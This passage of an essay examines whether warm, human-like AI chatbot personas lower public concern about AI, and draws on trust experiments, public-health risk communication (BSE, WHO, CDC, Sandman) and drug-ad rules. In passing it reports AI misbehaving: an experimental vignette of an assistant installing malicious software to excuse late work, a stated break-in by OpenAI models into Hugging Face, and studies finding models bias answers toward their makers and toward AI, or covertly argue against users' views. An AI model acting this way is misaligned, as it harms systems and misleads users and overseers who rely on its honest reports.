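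All the authors did this work at Google Research, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer, though the authors published the conversations for others to examine. The conversations were short, written and about harmless subjects. A voice that someone hears every day, or turns to in a crisis, might have a different effect.

Human-like wording makes little difference either. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of fictional products, such as two personal assistants or two tools for diagnosing illness. In each pair, one description used human terms, such as saying that the system "knows" or "decides" things, and the other avoided them. When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a gap that chance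 could easily produce.

Preferences differed between some products, which the totals don't show. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in one of the two rounds they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Everyone had to choose one product from each pair, and some explained that they distrusted both and had picked the lesser evil. The experiment therefore shows which wording people preferred, but it couldn't detect wording that made them more comfortable with both products.

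### The financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured perceived risk as well as trust. They had 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was named David or given a numbered bot name, and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. Each participant used one of the eight combinations and then rated how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation.

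People rated the fully human-like adviser 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale of human-likeness. Most of this difference came from the writing style and almost none from the name. But people's cognitive and affective trust didn't differ significantly across the eight versions. The Google experiment also made a machine seem more human without measurably increasing trust.

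Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk through both cognitive trust (thinking the adviser is competent) and affective trust (thinking it is kind). They compared people who found the adviser more human with people who found it less human, whichever version they had met. Those who found it more human trusted it more, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in the investment. But the detailed results don't support the claim about affective trust, which went with slightly higher perceived risk in some analyses and made no clear difference in others.

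The pattern also depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who thought they knew little, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with a fall of about 0.09 points in perceived risk through cognitive trust, on a seven-point scale. Among those who thought they knew a lot, this fall was only 0.06 points, and a direct rise of 0.16 points more than canceled it. This second group saw more risk in the adviser's advice when they found it more human, perhaps because they took its friendliness for salesmanship. Across the whole sample, people who found the adviser more human rated the investment as very slightly riskier, the opposite of what a reassuring design is meant to do.

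These comparisons can't show that human-likeness caused the trust. People who readily trust machines may also readily see them as human, in which case making an adviser friendlier wouldn't reduce anyone's concern. Also, the risk in question was losing money on an investment, not any danger from AI itself.

Some evidence does support the theory. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, as summarized by Reani and colleagues, people who saw a language model as more human thought its information was more accurate and rated the consequences of possible misinformation as less risky. The theory may therefore be right about some people and some tasks. But designers who want to use it must first change how much people trust the machine, and the experiments that tried to do this directly mostly failed.

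### An assistant that plays down a danger

The experiment that comes closest to testing reassurance had an AI assistant argue that experts had exaggerated a danger. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city that was planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had found risks in the project and wanted the city to set money aside for those risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after talking to the assistant.

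The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. It added warmth through greetings, praise and emojis for half of the participants and kept a neutral tone for the other half. The researchers also varied whether it explained its points with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personal analogies reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or analogies alone made this reduction about 7 points smaller, but an assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as one with neither. Neither feature significantly changed people's trust in the assistant or detectably affected their decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

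The evidence is too weak to conclude that warmth backfires. The effect was smaller than the study could reliably detect, and it was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the length and readability of the answers. The large shift in decisions is more convincing, but the study had no group without an assistant, so some people may have changed their minds anyway. Still, only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to the experts' side, so the movement was mostly in the direction the assistant argued for.

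If this result carries over to AI, a company that wanted to lower public concern would gain much more from what its chatbot told people about the danger than from a warm voice. Users can check an argument, unlike a tone. But the people in this experiment had no prior knowledge of Harborview, and many abandoned the experts' view after a short conversation with a chatbot that had no better evidence.

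### When human-like design unsettles people

The average effect in the Google experiment was near zero, but people in different countries reacted in opposite ways. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions of the chatbot. Japanese participants reported less trust, and less desire to use it again, when it looked and wrote like a person but kept a factual, unemotional manner. These results are provisional because only about 100 people in each country tried each version, but they suggest that releasing one persona worldwide could calm some people and put off others.

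Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the Japanese participants may have experienced the uncanny valley, unease at something almost but not quite human. A banking experiment by Aubel and colleagues, which Reani and colleagues describe, found hints of the same effect. The machine's most human-like appearance made the interaction seem riskier.

An older experiment by Kim and McGill, also in their summary, put human eyes on gambling machines, which made gambling seem less risky to people who felt powerful and more risky to people who felt powerless. Nobody has shown that chatbots affect fear of AI in the same way. If they did, a human face would be a poor way to reassure the public, because it would make AI more alarming to people who feel they have no control over what AI companies do.

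### Why less trust is not better-placed trust

Explicit warnings have a clearer effect on trust than friendly design does. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about health topics such as arthritis and loneliness. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first worked through a series of cards that described particular risks, with an example of each.

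People who had seen the cards gave chatbots an average trust score of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who had seen only the disclaimer, a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general, while an explanation of how language models produce errors made no clear additional difference. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 among people who had seen them and 3.97 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

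Lower trust may not help. Suppose a chatbot answers ten health questions and gets eight right. A woman who believes everything accepts eight right answers and two wrong ones. If a warning makes her reject half of the answers at random, she will on average accept four right answers and one wrong one. She trusts the chatbot much less, but the answers she accepts are only as reliable as before, and she has rejected four right ones. Her trust would be better placed if she learned to spot the two wrong answers and kept believing the rest.

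Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so they can't say whether the warning had this benefit. Participants' written comments afterward were not very encouraging. Many resolved to verify important information but rarely explained what they would verify or how, and one decided that AI couldn't be trusted.

Among people who did not see the cards, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered these people's trust more than other people's, which brought them closer to the better informed. If the better informed had roughly the right level of trust, the cards corrected a real mistake. But only people who already understood language models became more confident in their decisions after seeing the cards, while the others lost some trust without gaining any guidance.

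O'Neill's objection to building trust for its own sake therefore applies to reducing it too.

Warnings about a chatbot's answers may also fail to raise wider concern about AI, even when people come to think less of those answers. In a trial of real-time alerts inside conversations, *Safety Nudges* (2026) compared users' opinions in two successive weeks. Their rating of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87, but their overall trust in chatbots and their concern about manipulation by AI hardly changed. Concern about false information fell slightly, but not significantly.

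### From one chatbot to AI in general

One AI's bad behavior can lower people's opinion of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 700 Americans read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. People who read about the malicious chatbot rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to behave immorally than people who read about the harmless one did (3.93 versus 2.74 on a seven-point scale). Reading about a malicious human assistant affected opinions of human assistants in much the same way.

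A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general. One AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but one human's misconduct didn't lower their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as very similar to each other, which would also help trust in one product spread to others.

However, the researchers compared bad conduct only with neutral conduct, so they don't know whether an especially kind or helpful AI would improve the reputation of other AIs. It might not, because people expect machines to work and may notice only the failures. If only bad impressions spread, a company's warm persona would benefit that company at most, while a break-in by its model would harm the whole industry.

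People who use chatbots tend to have better opinions of AI. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* describes two surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT, in which people who had tried it were more likely to move from having no opinion on medical AI to thinking its benefits outweighed its risks. These people may have been more open to AI in the first place. That is a less likely explanation for some experiments that got people to use ChatGPT and also found that their attitudes to AI became more favorable. But ChatGPT gives useful answers as well as sounding friendly, and either could improve people's opinions. If people like AI better because it helped them write a letter, they have learned something true about its usefulness, and the persona may not have affected their opinion.

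Meanwhile, the public as a whole has become more wary. The same two surveys found growing caution about medical AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance of AI fell over the same period in five of the seven situations it covered. The share of responses that called a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Americans also became more concerned about AI, even as many people began using chatbots daily.

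Public concern about AI can rise even if friendly chatbots reassure the people who use them. Suppose half of the population uses chatbots, that using one lowers the share of worried people by 5 points, and that alarming news raises it by 15 points among users and nonusers alike. Concern would then rise by 10 points among users, by 15 among nonusers and by 12.5 overall. The rise in the national figures rules out only a calming effect large enough to outweigh everything else people hear about AI.

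Many people also like chatbots while worrying about them. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about their potential risks, so at least 47% felt both. If the affect heuristic were very strong here, far fewer enthusiasts would be worried.

The political argument depends on whether calmer people would ask for less regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a survey of 1,099 Americans, examines trust in AI, trust in the companies and government that are supposed to control it, and perceived risk as separate predictors of support for slowing or banning AI. Separating them is useful because someone may trust a chatbot without trusting its maker. But this kind of survey can't show how changing a chatbot's persona would affect people's political views.

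A persona might also influence people over months of use, but most of the experiments lasted less than an hour. Two longer studies suggest different things about gradual influence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. They initially preferred emotional support from humans, but their preference shifted toward AI, even when nobody had asked them to discuss their feelings. Routine use can evidently change how people relate to a chatbot, but that doesn't mean it changes their minds about the chatbot's dangers.

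The other study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), tested political opinions directly. Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this had little effect on people's political views, although earlier studies had found that a single conversation with a chatbot told to change someone's mind can be very persuasive. A covert effort to calm people about AI might be similarly weak, since most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with AI policy. A warm voice might have more effect than the hidden arguments did because it is present in every conversation, or less because it contains no argument.

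A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give several thousand people the same chatbot for a few months, randomly vary only its warmth, and measure before and after how worried they were about AI and what regulation they wanted. AI companies are best placed to run this test because they already adjust the tone of their chatbots for millions of users. Until someone runs it, claims that friendly chatbots lower public concern or that they are harmless are guesses.

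### Chatbots' own answers about the danger of AI

Someone who asks a friendly chatbot how dangerous AI is may get an alarming reply. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The models' median answer was 10%, twice the median AI researchers had given to the same question. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of human control over AI as the most likely cause. The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher figures.

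A company can therefore sell a chatbot that has a soothing manner but gives alarming answers about AI. This makes it harder to believe that the leading developers have trained their models to play down the danger. But few people ask a chatbot about extinction in everyday use, so many users will experience the soothing manner without ever seeing the figure. Kauk also questioned the models without the extra instructions that companies add in their own apps, so the answers in those apps may be different.

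The answers could also mislead people because the models agreed with each other far more than researchers do. The middle 90% of models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. A user who consulted three chatbots would probably conclude that experts agree on about 10%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by their developers' training. Surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. The models' agreement is therefore not independent evidence about the danger, and it hides the experts' disagreement, much as a tone of mild unease would.

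Chatbots can also favor their makers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI investment boom was to collapse, varying only the company the user was considering investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a possible conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and one of Google's Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

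Other tests have found a more general enthusiasm. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with competitors'. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that when models included AI in a list of recommended investments, careers or fields of study, they usually put it first. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%.

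These tests covered money and prestige, but not danger. If the affect heuristic works as psychologists think, though, people who hear an inflated account of AI's benefits may also come to think it safer. An inflated account could matter more than a cheerful tone, because people would take it as information, and few users would notice that a salary estimate was 10% too high. Researchers could use Betley and colleagues' method to look for a bias about danger. They would ask a chatbot how likely a company's newest model is to cause serious harm, change only the company's name, and check whether the estimate is lower for the chatbot's own maker.

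## What public health has learned about reassurance

Health officials have been talking to frightened people for much longer than AI companies have, and they have written a good deal of advice about it. Most of that advice is against trying too hard to calm people down, because they think soothing statements often fail to do so and damage the public's trust when officials most need it.

### The official guidelines

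In early 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) began developing guidelines for talking to the public during disease outbreaks. Its staff reviewed the research on risk communication, picked out the few practices that seemed to separate success from failure, and asked outbreak specialists from many countries to assess them. The published guidelines (WHO, 2005) cover five practices: building trust, announcing outbreaks early, being transparent, understanding the public and planning ahead.

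WHO lists avoiding excessive reassurance among the measures that build trust, and warns that many people will find this counterintuitive. It reasons that people who distrust officials are more afraid and less willing to follow instructions. They also tend to overestimate a danger when officials withhold information, and the longer officials hold back bad news, the more frightening it seems when it comes out. Panics are rare, according to WHO, and even rarer when officials have been candid, though fear of causing one may lead officials to keep quiet.

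WHO makes trust its overriding goal, which is the kind of aim O'Neill called stupid. Like O'Neill, the researcher Charlotte Dries says in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that communicators should aim to be trustworthy. The two aims differ less in practice than they seem to, because a trustworthy official would already do most of what WHO recommends for winning trust. For example, WHO suggests letting prominent critics observe or even take part in officials' decisions, which "reduces the need for trust and increases trust." It also accepts that officials' actions affect trust more than their words.

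The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* for anyone who speaks for an organization in an emergency. Its current chapters were last updated between 2014 and 2019. The introduction, CDC's *CERC* (2018), sets out six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being right can include telling people what officials don't yet know and how they are trying to find out.

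The manual allows reassurance. One of its model statements comes from Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, who said in July 2014 that Ebola posed little risk to the general American population and that it was important to understand how the disease spreads. Frieden could say this because scientists already knew that Ebola spreads through direct contact with bodily fluids, which made a large American outbreak unlikely, and anyone who doubted him could look this up.

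### Hazard, outrage and the seesaw

Sandman, whose ideas inform much of this advice, treats risk as hazard plus outrage. The CDC manual defines hazard as the physical, structural and economic damage an event causes, and outrage as the concern, fear and anger people feel about it. Good risk communication keeps outrage in proportion to hazard, so that people's concern is calibrated to the real danger and leads them to act accordingly.

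Outrage can be high when the hazard to any one person is low. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Sandman observed in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (2003), written for the CDC, that people knew their own chance of infection was small. They were upset anyway, because the attacks were dreaded, memorable, morally charged, hard to understand and under someone else's control. Much of this also applies to AI. Wynne's account of the dispute over nuclear power also showed that outrage isn't always a mistake about the odds.

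Sandman (2004), in *How to Reassure Without Over-Reassuring*, sets strict rules for officials. They should never call anything "safe," though they may call it safer than it used to be. If they say a disaster is unlikely, they should add that it would be awful, and vice versa. They should put good news in a subordinate clause, for example by saying that although no new cases of West Nile virus have appeared this month, staff are still testing dead birds. They may reassure people only when they are "virtually certain" that events won't turn out worse.

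The reason for this caution is that officials lose only a little credibility if they have to announce that things are better than expected, but a lot if things are worse. A second announcement that things are worse destroys whatever credibility is left. Reassurance can also destroy credibility when it is literally true. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility announced that the plant was "cooling according to design." The statement was true because engineers design nuclear plants to cool even after serious mistakes, as the utility's head of public relations later explained to Sandman, but it still ruined the company's credibility.

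Sandman also thinks that alarming statements can calm people. When people are of two minds about a danger, he argues, they lean toward whichever side the speaker neglects, as if on a seesaw. His example is an American rule that made chemical plants tell their neighbors about the worst accident they could have. Neighbors worried when companies dismissed such an accident as too unlikely to worry about, but soon pointed out how unlikely it was when companies dwelt on how many people it could kill. Sandman supports his argument with stories, not measurements, so this effect may be less dependable than he suggests.

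If frankness does calm people, that complicates the case of AI companies that warn about AI. A film that opens with tombstones might calm people more than a cheerful one would, but a company that chose the tombstones for that reason would still be using frankness to reassure. A company with a better motive would stay frank even if it found that this made people more worried.

Sandman admits that he is at one end of a continuum and that other experts are more moderate. He tells officials to aim for his extreme because the pressures of a crisis will push them back toward the middle. This corrects for a known bias, much like toning down a chatbot that users find too human. But he also advises officials to err on the alarming side because they lose less credibility that way, and this could leave people more worried than the evidence warrants. Still, the core of his advice is widely shared. Northwest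 Center for Public Health Practice's *Don't Over Reassure*, a short training page, also warns that too much reassurance can backfire, and says the goal is to help people make decisions about their own well-being.

### What British officials said about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease," is a fatal brain disease first identified in British cattle in 1986. By February 24, 1988, government ministers knew that civil servants were concerned about a possible link between BSE and human health, but they didn't share those concerns with the public. The official line was that the risk of transmission was remote and that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. This was good evidence that he believed beef was safe, but it gave the public almost no evidence that he was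 right.

On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that scientists had identified ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. The most likely explanation was that the patients had been exposed to BSE. By February 2001 the new variant had killed 86 people, and doctors knew of eight more who had it.

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still concluded that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and that the public felt betrayed when the government announced the probable link.

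In Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, Nick Brown, by then agriculture minister, summarizes the Phillips inquiry's findings in detail. Officials hadn't trusted the public to understand risk and uncertainty, and in Phillips's words the object of their presentation "was sedation." Ministers had gone beyond their officials' advice when they assured people that beef was safe. Scientists who dissented were often derided, and nobody had planned what to do if a link was found. As a Labour minister describing a Conservative government's failures, Brown had a motive to be harsh, but he kept to the inquiry's findings and declined to endorse a colleague's allegation that civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress their data.

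Officials had grounds for saying that beef was probably safe, because people had long eaten sheep with scrapie, a disease similar to BSE, with no known harm. But they left out the "probably." Officials who give unqualified promises about twenty separate risks, each with a 5% chance of proving real, should expect to be wrong about one of them, and people will remember that one.

Reassurance may also have made the danger worse. The government had rules to keep the riskiest parts of cattle out of food, but the inquiry found that officials didn't enforce them vigorously enough. It thought ministers should have stressed how important the rules were instead of giving the impression that BSE posed no risk to humans. Slaughterhouse workers who hear that beef is safe have less reason to take care when they remove a spinal cord. Reassuring messages about AI might similarly make the people who build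 and regulate it less careful.

The BSE disaster shows that honest officials can do serious damage by reassuring people. This matters for AI because many developers who play down its dangers are probably sincere. But one disaster isn't evidence that reassurance usually fails. The famous cases are nearly all failures because nobody holds a public inquiry when officials correctly call something safe.

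The government responded to the scandal mostly with institutional changes. It set up a Food Standards Agency, mainly to protect consumers, and the agency's board meets in public and publishes its advice to ministers. Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind his decisions. These changes let people check official reassurance for themselves, which a more skillful press office would not have done.

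### What candor does to trust

Experiments can test whether candor works better than reassurance. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes messages that were either vague about a vaccine or clear about its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept a vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

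In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that when candor about side effects makes people hesitate, they have a specific reason, and officials can still discuss with them whether it is good enough. People who suspect officials of hiding something are much harder to answer.

If people react to AI the same way, they will trust a company more when it is open about AI's dangers, and they will also worry more about the technology. That would be a success by the standard of calibrated concern, as long as the worry was warranted.

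Other experiments suggest that candor does less harm than Petersen and colleagues found. In an April 2021 trial summarized by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service's website, or a more balanced one that disclosed uncertainties. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more so. The same researchers found that balance didn't make messages about nuclear power, a closer comparison with AI, less trustworthy either. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* also reported that balanced information had little effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. Perhaps the harm depends on how bad the disclosed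 drawbacks are.

Candor seems to help most when events turn out badly. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had 800 people read a made-up statement in which a health authority said a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In some versions the authority acknowledged uncertainty, and in one it expressed none. When the finding was later overturned, people kept more trust in an authority that had admitted and explained the uncertainty. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran a similar trial with 328 British adults. Those who had read a confident announcement lost more trust and more of their willingness to be vaccinated after seeing conflicting information. The public's reaction to the BSE announcement followed the same pattern.

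When nothing goes wrong, admitting uncertainty has little effect on trust. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the communicator. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no clear effect. This weakens WHO's general claim that more transparency produces more trust. It weakens the usual excuse for hiding uncertainty even more, because officials who expect candor to destroy trust are probably wrong.

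These averages combine different kinds of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly worsened people's attitudes, by 0.12. Uncertainty about AI is largely disagreement among experts. But an effect of 0.12 is tiny. In a group of 100 people ranked from worst attitude to best, it would move an average person from about 50th place to 45th. A company that told its users about the experts' disagreement would probably worsen their attitudes only slightly.

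Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people trust a communicator less for expressing doubt about evidence that supports their existing beliefs. If so, someone who loves ChatGPT may resent caveats about AI's benefits, while someone who fears AI may resent caveats about its dangers. A company that adjusted its caveats to please each of them would give neither an accurate picture.

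### When officials exaggerate doubt

Officials can also mislead people by overstating uncertainty. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reported that the CDC had changed its website to say that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although extensive research had found none. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, had ordered the change.

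*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested the effect of the new wording. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, researchers split 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old page, the new page or neither. People who read the new page thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

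In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), a co-author of the research says that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt out of proportion to the evidence. The researchers still favor openness about real uncertainty. They want agencies to document new messages, check them against the evidence and, if possible, test them before publication.

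For AI, this means that "experts disagree" is an honest answer to some questions and an evasion of others. Experts disagree about the chance that people will lose control of AI, but not about whether OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that answered questions about the break-in by talking about scientific uncertainty would exaggerate the doubt. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake if they treat every disaster that nobody can rule out as likely.

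### Persuading or informing

Health agencies often try to change what people do as well as what they know. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used slogans such as "masks save lives" to get people to wear masks, without helping them weigh the evidence. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, regard both persuading and informing as reasonable goals but warn that they can conflict. They conflict least when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for the measles vaccine, because an accurate account of the vaccine is also persuasive. But for some women it isn't clear whether the benefits of breast cancer screening outweigh the harms, so a leaflet that tries to increase attendance will differ greatly from one that helps a woman choose.

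There is a good case for persuasion in an emergency. Many people want clear instructions and don't want to study the evidence behind them. If officials dwell on doubts about masks, fewer people may wear them, and those who don't may infect others who had no say in the matter. People could also die while officials wait for better evidence. Oxman and colleagues therefore accept that persuasion may be justified despite important uncertainty, especially when a threat is serious and urgent and people's behavior affects others. Officials should still acknowledge the uncertainty, publish their reasons and avoid distorting the evidence. They should also be confident that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons for persuading.

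Health agencies don't always meet these conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration required the makers of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu to state that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications, while the CDC was free to claim that they did.

Reassurance about AI does poorly on these conditions. Well-informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so no company can expect most of them to agree that the public should worry less. The emergency argument also gives more support to campaigners who warn about AI without exaggerating than to companies that reassure people about it. An official who persuades someone to wear a mask adds a precaution, whereas a company that persuades voters to stop worrying about AI may remove one.

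Officials who relieve unfounded fears of a vaccine save lives, and a developer could argue that reassurance about AI does the same, because fear may be delaying the cures AI will bring. The comparison works better for a single, well-tested medical AI tool that patients can refuse than for advanced AI in general. Vaccine trials count side effects, independent regulators review the results, and in many countries people can refuse the injection. Nobody can opt out of living in a society that is building advanced AI.

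### How far an AI company resembles a health agency

Health agencies have some authority to persuade people because they act on behalf of the public and answer to elected governments, though BSE shows that they can misuse it. An AI company sells the product it would be reassuring people about, so its position is closer to the beef industry's than to the health department's. If even officials with a public duty shouldn't offer more reassurance than the evidence supports, a seller has less excuse for doing so.

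Agencies also often have data on the hazard. They can count infections and side effects, so they can accurately tell people that a vaccine's risk is small. AI companies can count some failures, such as wrong answers, but not the catastrophes that experts disagree about. BSE is the closest match, because officials in 1988 couldn't yet know whether it would harm people. It is also the case in which reassurance failed most badly.

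An agency can usually tell frightened people what to do, such as boil their water or stay indoors. The CDC manual recommends this because meaningful action calms anxiety and gives people some sense of control. In *Crisis Communication*, Sandman (2003) likewise includes offering people things to do among six basic strategies. A chatbot's user can check important answers or avoid sharing private information, but those steps do nothing about mass unemployment or loss of control over AI. For such dangers, the most useful things an ordinary person can do are political, such as voting or writing to a legislator. A company that followed the manual would therefore help worried users find out how to influence AI policy, including how to support regulation the company dislikes, rather than just give its chatbot a soothing persona.

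The rule against over-reassurance applies easily to AI products. By Sandman's standard, a company can promise that its chatbot won't show advertisements, because it controls whether the chatbot does. But it can't tell people that AI as a whole is safe, because it can't be virtually certain that events won't prove worse. The rule covers impressions as well as statements, since Phillips criticized ministers for giving the impression that BSE posed no risk to humans. A company that used a persona to give a similar impression of AI would break the rule even if it made no false claims.

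WHO's advice to announce bad news early also suits AI companies, which are usually the first to learn that their models have misbehaved. Companies may have to keep some details of a security failure secret for a while, and WHO allows for that if officials say openly what they are withholding and why. Sandman also tells organizations to log every decision to omit or soften information, along with the reasoning and any dissent. This would take an AI company little effort, and an outside reviewer could later use the log to judge whether the company had been honest about its risks.

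Sandman's advice to err on the alarming side applies less well to AI companies. He designed it for officials whose instinct is to reassure. Many AI companies share that instinct, but David Sacks has accused Anthropic of profiting from fear. If a company does profit from fear, advising it to sound more alarming would make its bias worse. AI companies should instead state the range of expert opinion as accurately as they can.

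The risk that over-reassurance will backfire may also deter AI companies less than it deters health officials. In an outbreak, the truth often comes out within weeks. With BSE, it came out eight years after the first recorded warning to ministers, and the worst dangers of AI could take longer to appear or never appear. If they do appear, the executives who reassured the public may have sold their shares and left by then, so self-interest may not stop companies from over-reassuring people.

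The advice to be human comes closest to supporting friendly design. The CDC wants officials to express empathy, and Sandman thinks most of them sound too cold. But he tells them to show the feelings they have and never fake any. An official following that advice who says she is worried about her own children is telling the truth. A chatbot trained to sound concerned may not feel anything, so its developer can't assume the advice applies to it.

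Sandman advises officials to make their content more tentative than their tone, and to say calmly that they could easily be wrong. A chatbot could do the same by describing AI's dangers frankly in a warm and steady voice. That would be a good way to answer users who ask about those dangers, though few do.

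## What the law asks of companies that sell risky products

The rules for sellers of other risky products fit an AI company's position better than advice for health officials does. Most of these rules cover what a seller claims. Unusually, some American rules on drug advertising also cover how the seller presents a warning.

### Drug advertisements

Among developed countries, only the United States and New Zealand let companies freely advertise prescription drugs to the public, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. American advertisers must still present a fair balance of benefits and risks. Television and radio advertisements that name a drug and what it treats must also include a "major statement" of the drug's main side effects and who shouldn't take it.

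Viewers can learn nothing from such a statement, even a complete one, if, for instance, a narrator rushes through it while a couple dances on a beach. A 2007 law therefore requires advertisers to present it in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the detailed rule in November 2023, and companies had to comply by November 20, 2024, according to Policy & Medicine.

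Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Final Rule and FAQ Regarding Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising* introduces the rule's five standards. Advertisers must state a drug's risks in language that consumers readily understand, and say them as clearly as the rest of the advertisement. On television, they must also show the risks as text while the voice reads them, and make that text easy to read. They may not add sounds or pictures that are likely to interfere with viewers' understanding of the risks.

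This rule comes closer to regulating tone than anything in AI law, but it leaves advertisers a lot of freedom. The FDA still allows creative elements during the major statement, including upbeat music, according to Citeline's *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present 'Major Statement' Simultaneously*. JD Supra's *I Can See Clearly Now* points out that the neutrality requirement applies to the statement, not the whole advertisement. An advertisement can still show a couple dancing as long as viewers can take in the warning.

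Advertisers use this freedom. *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* examined online advertisements, which the broadcast rule doesn't cover. The advertisements were more likely to show positive images than negative ones, even while presenting risks. They often put the risks in a small box that users had to scroll through, and their main parts didn't balance facts about risks and benefits. Because the study examined only what the advertisements contained, it can't show whether a smiling face makes people forget a warning.

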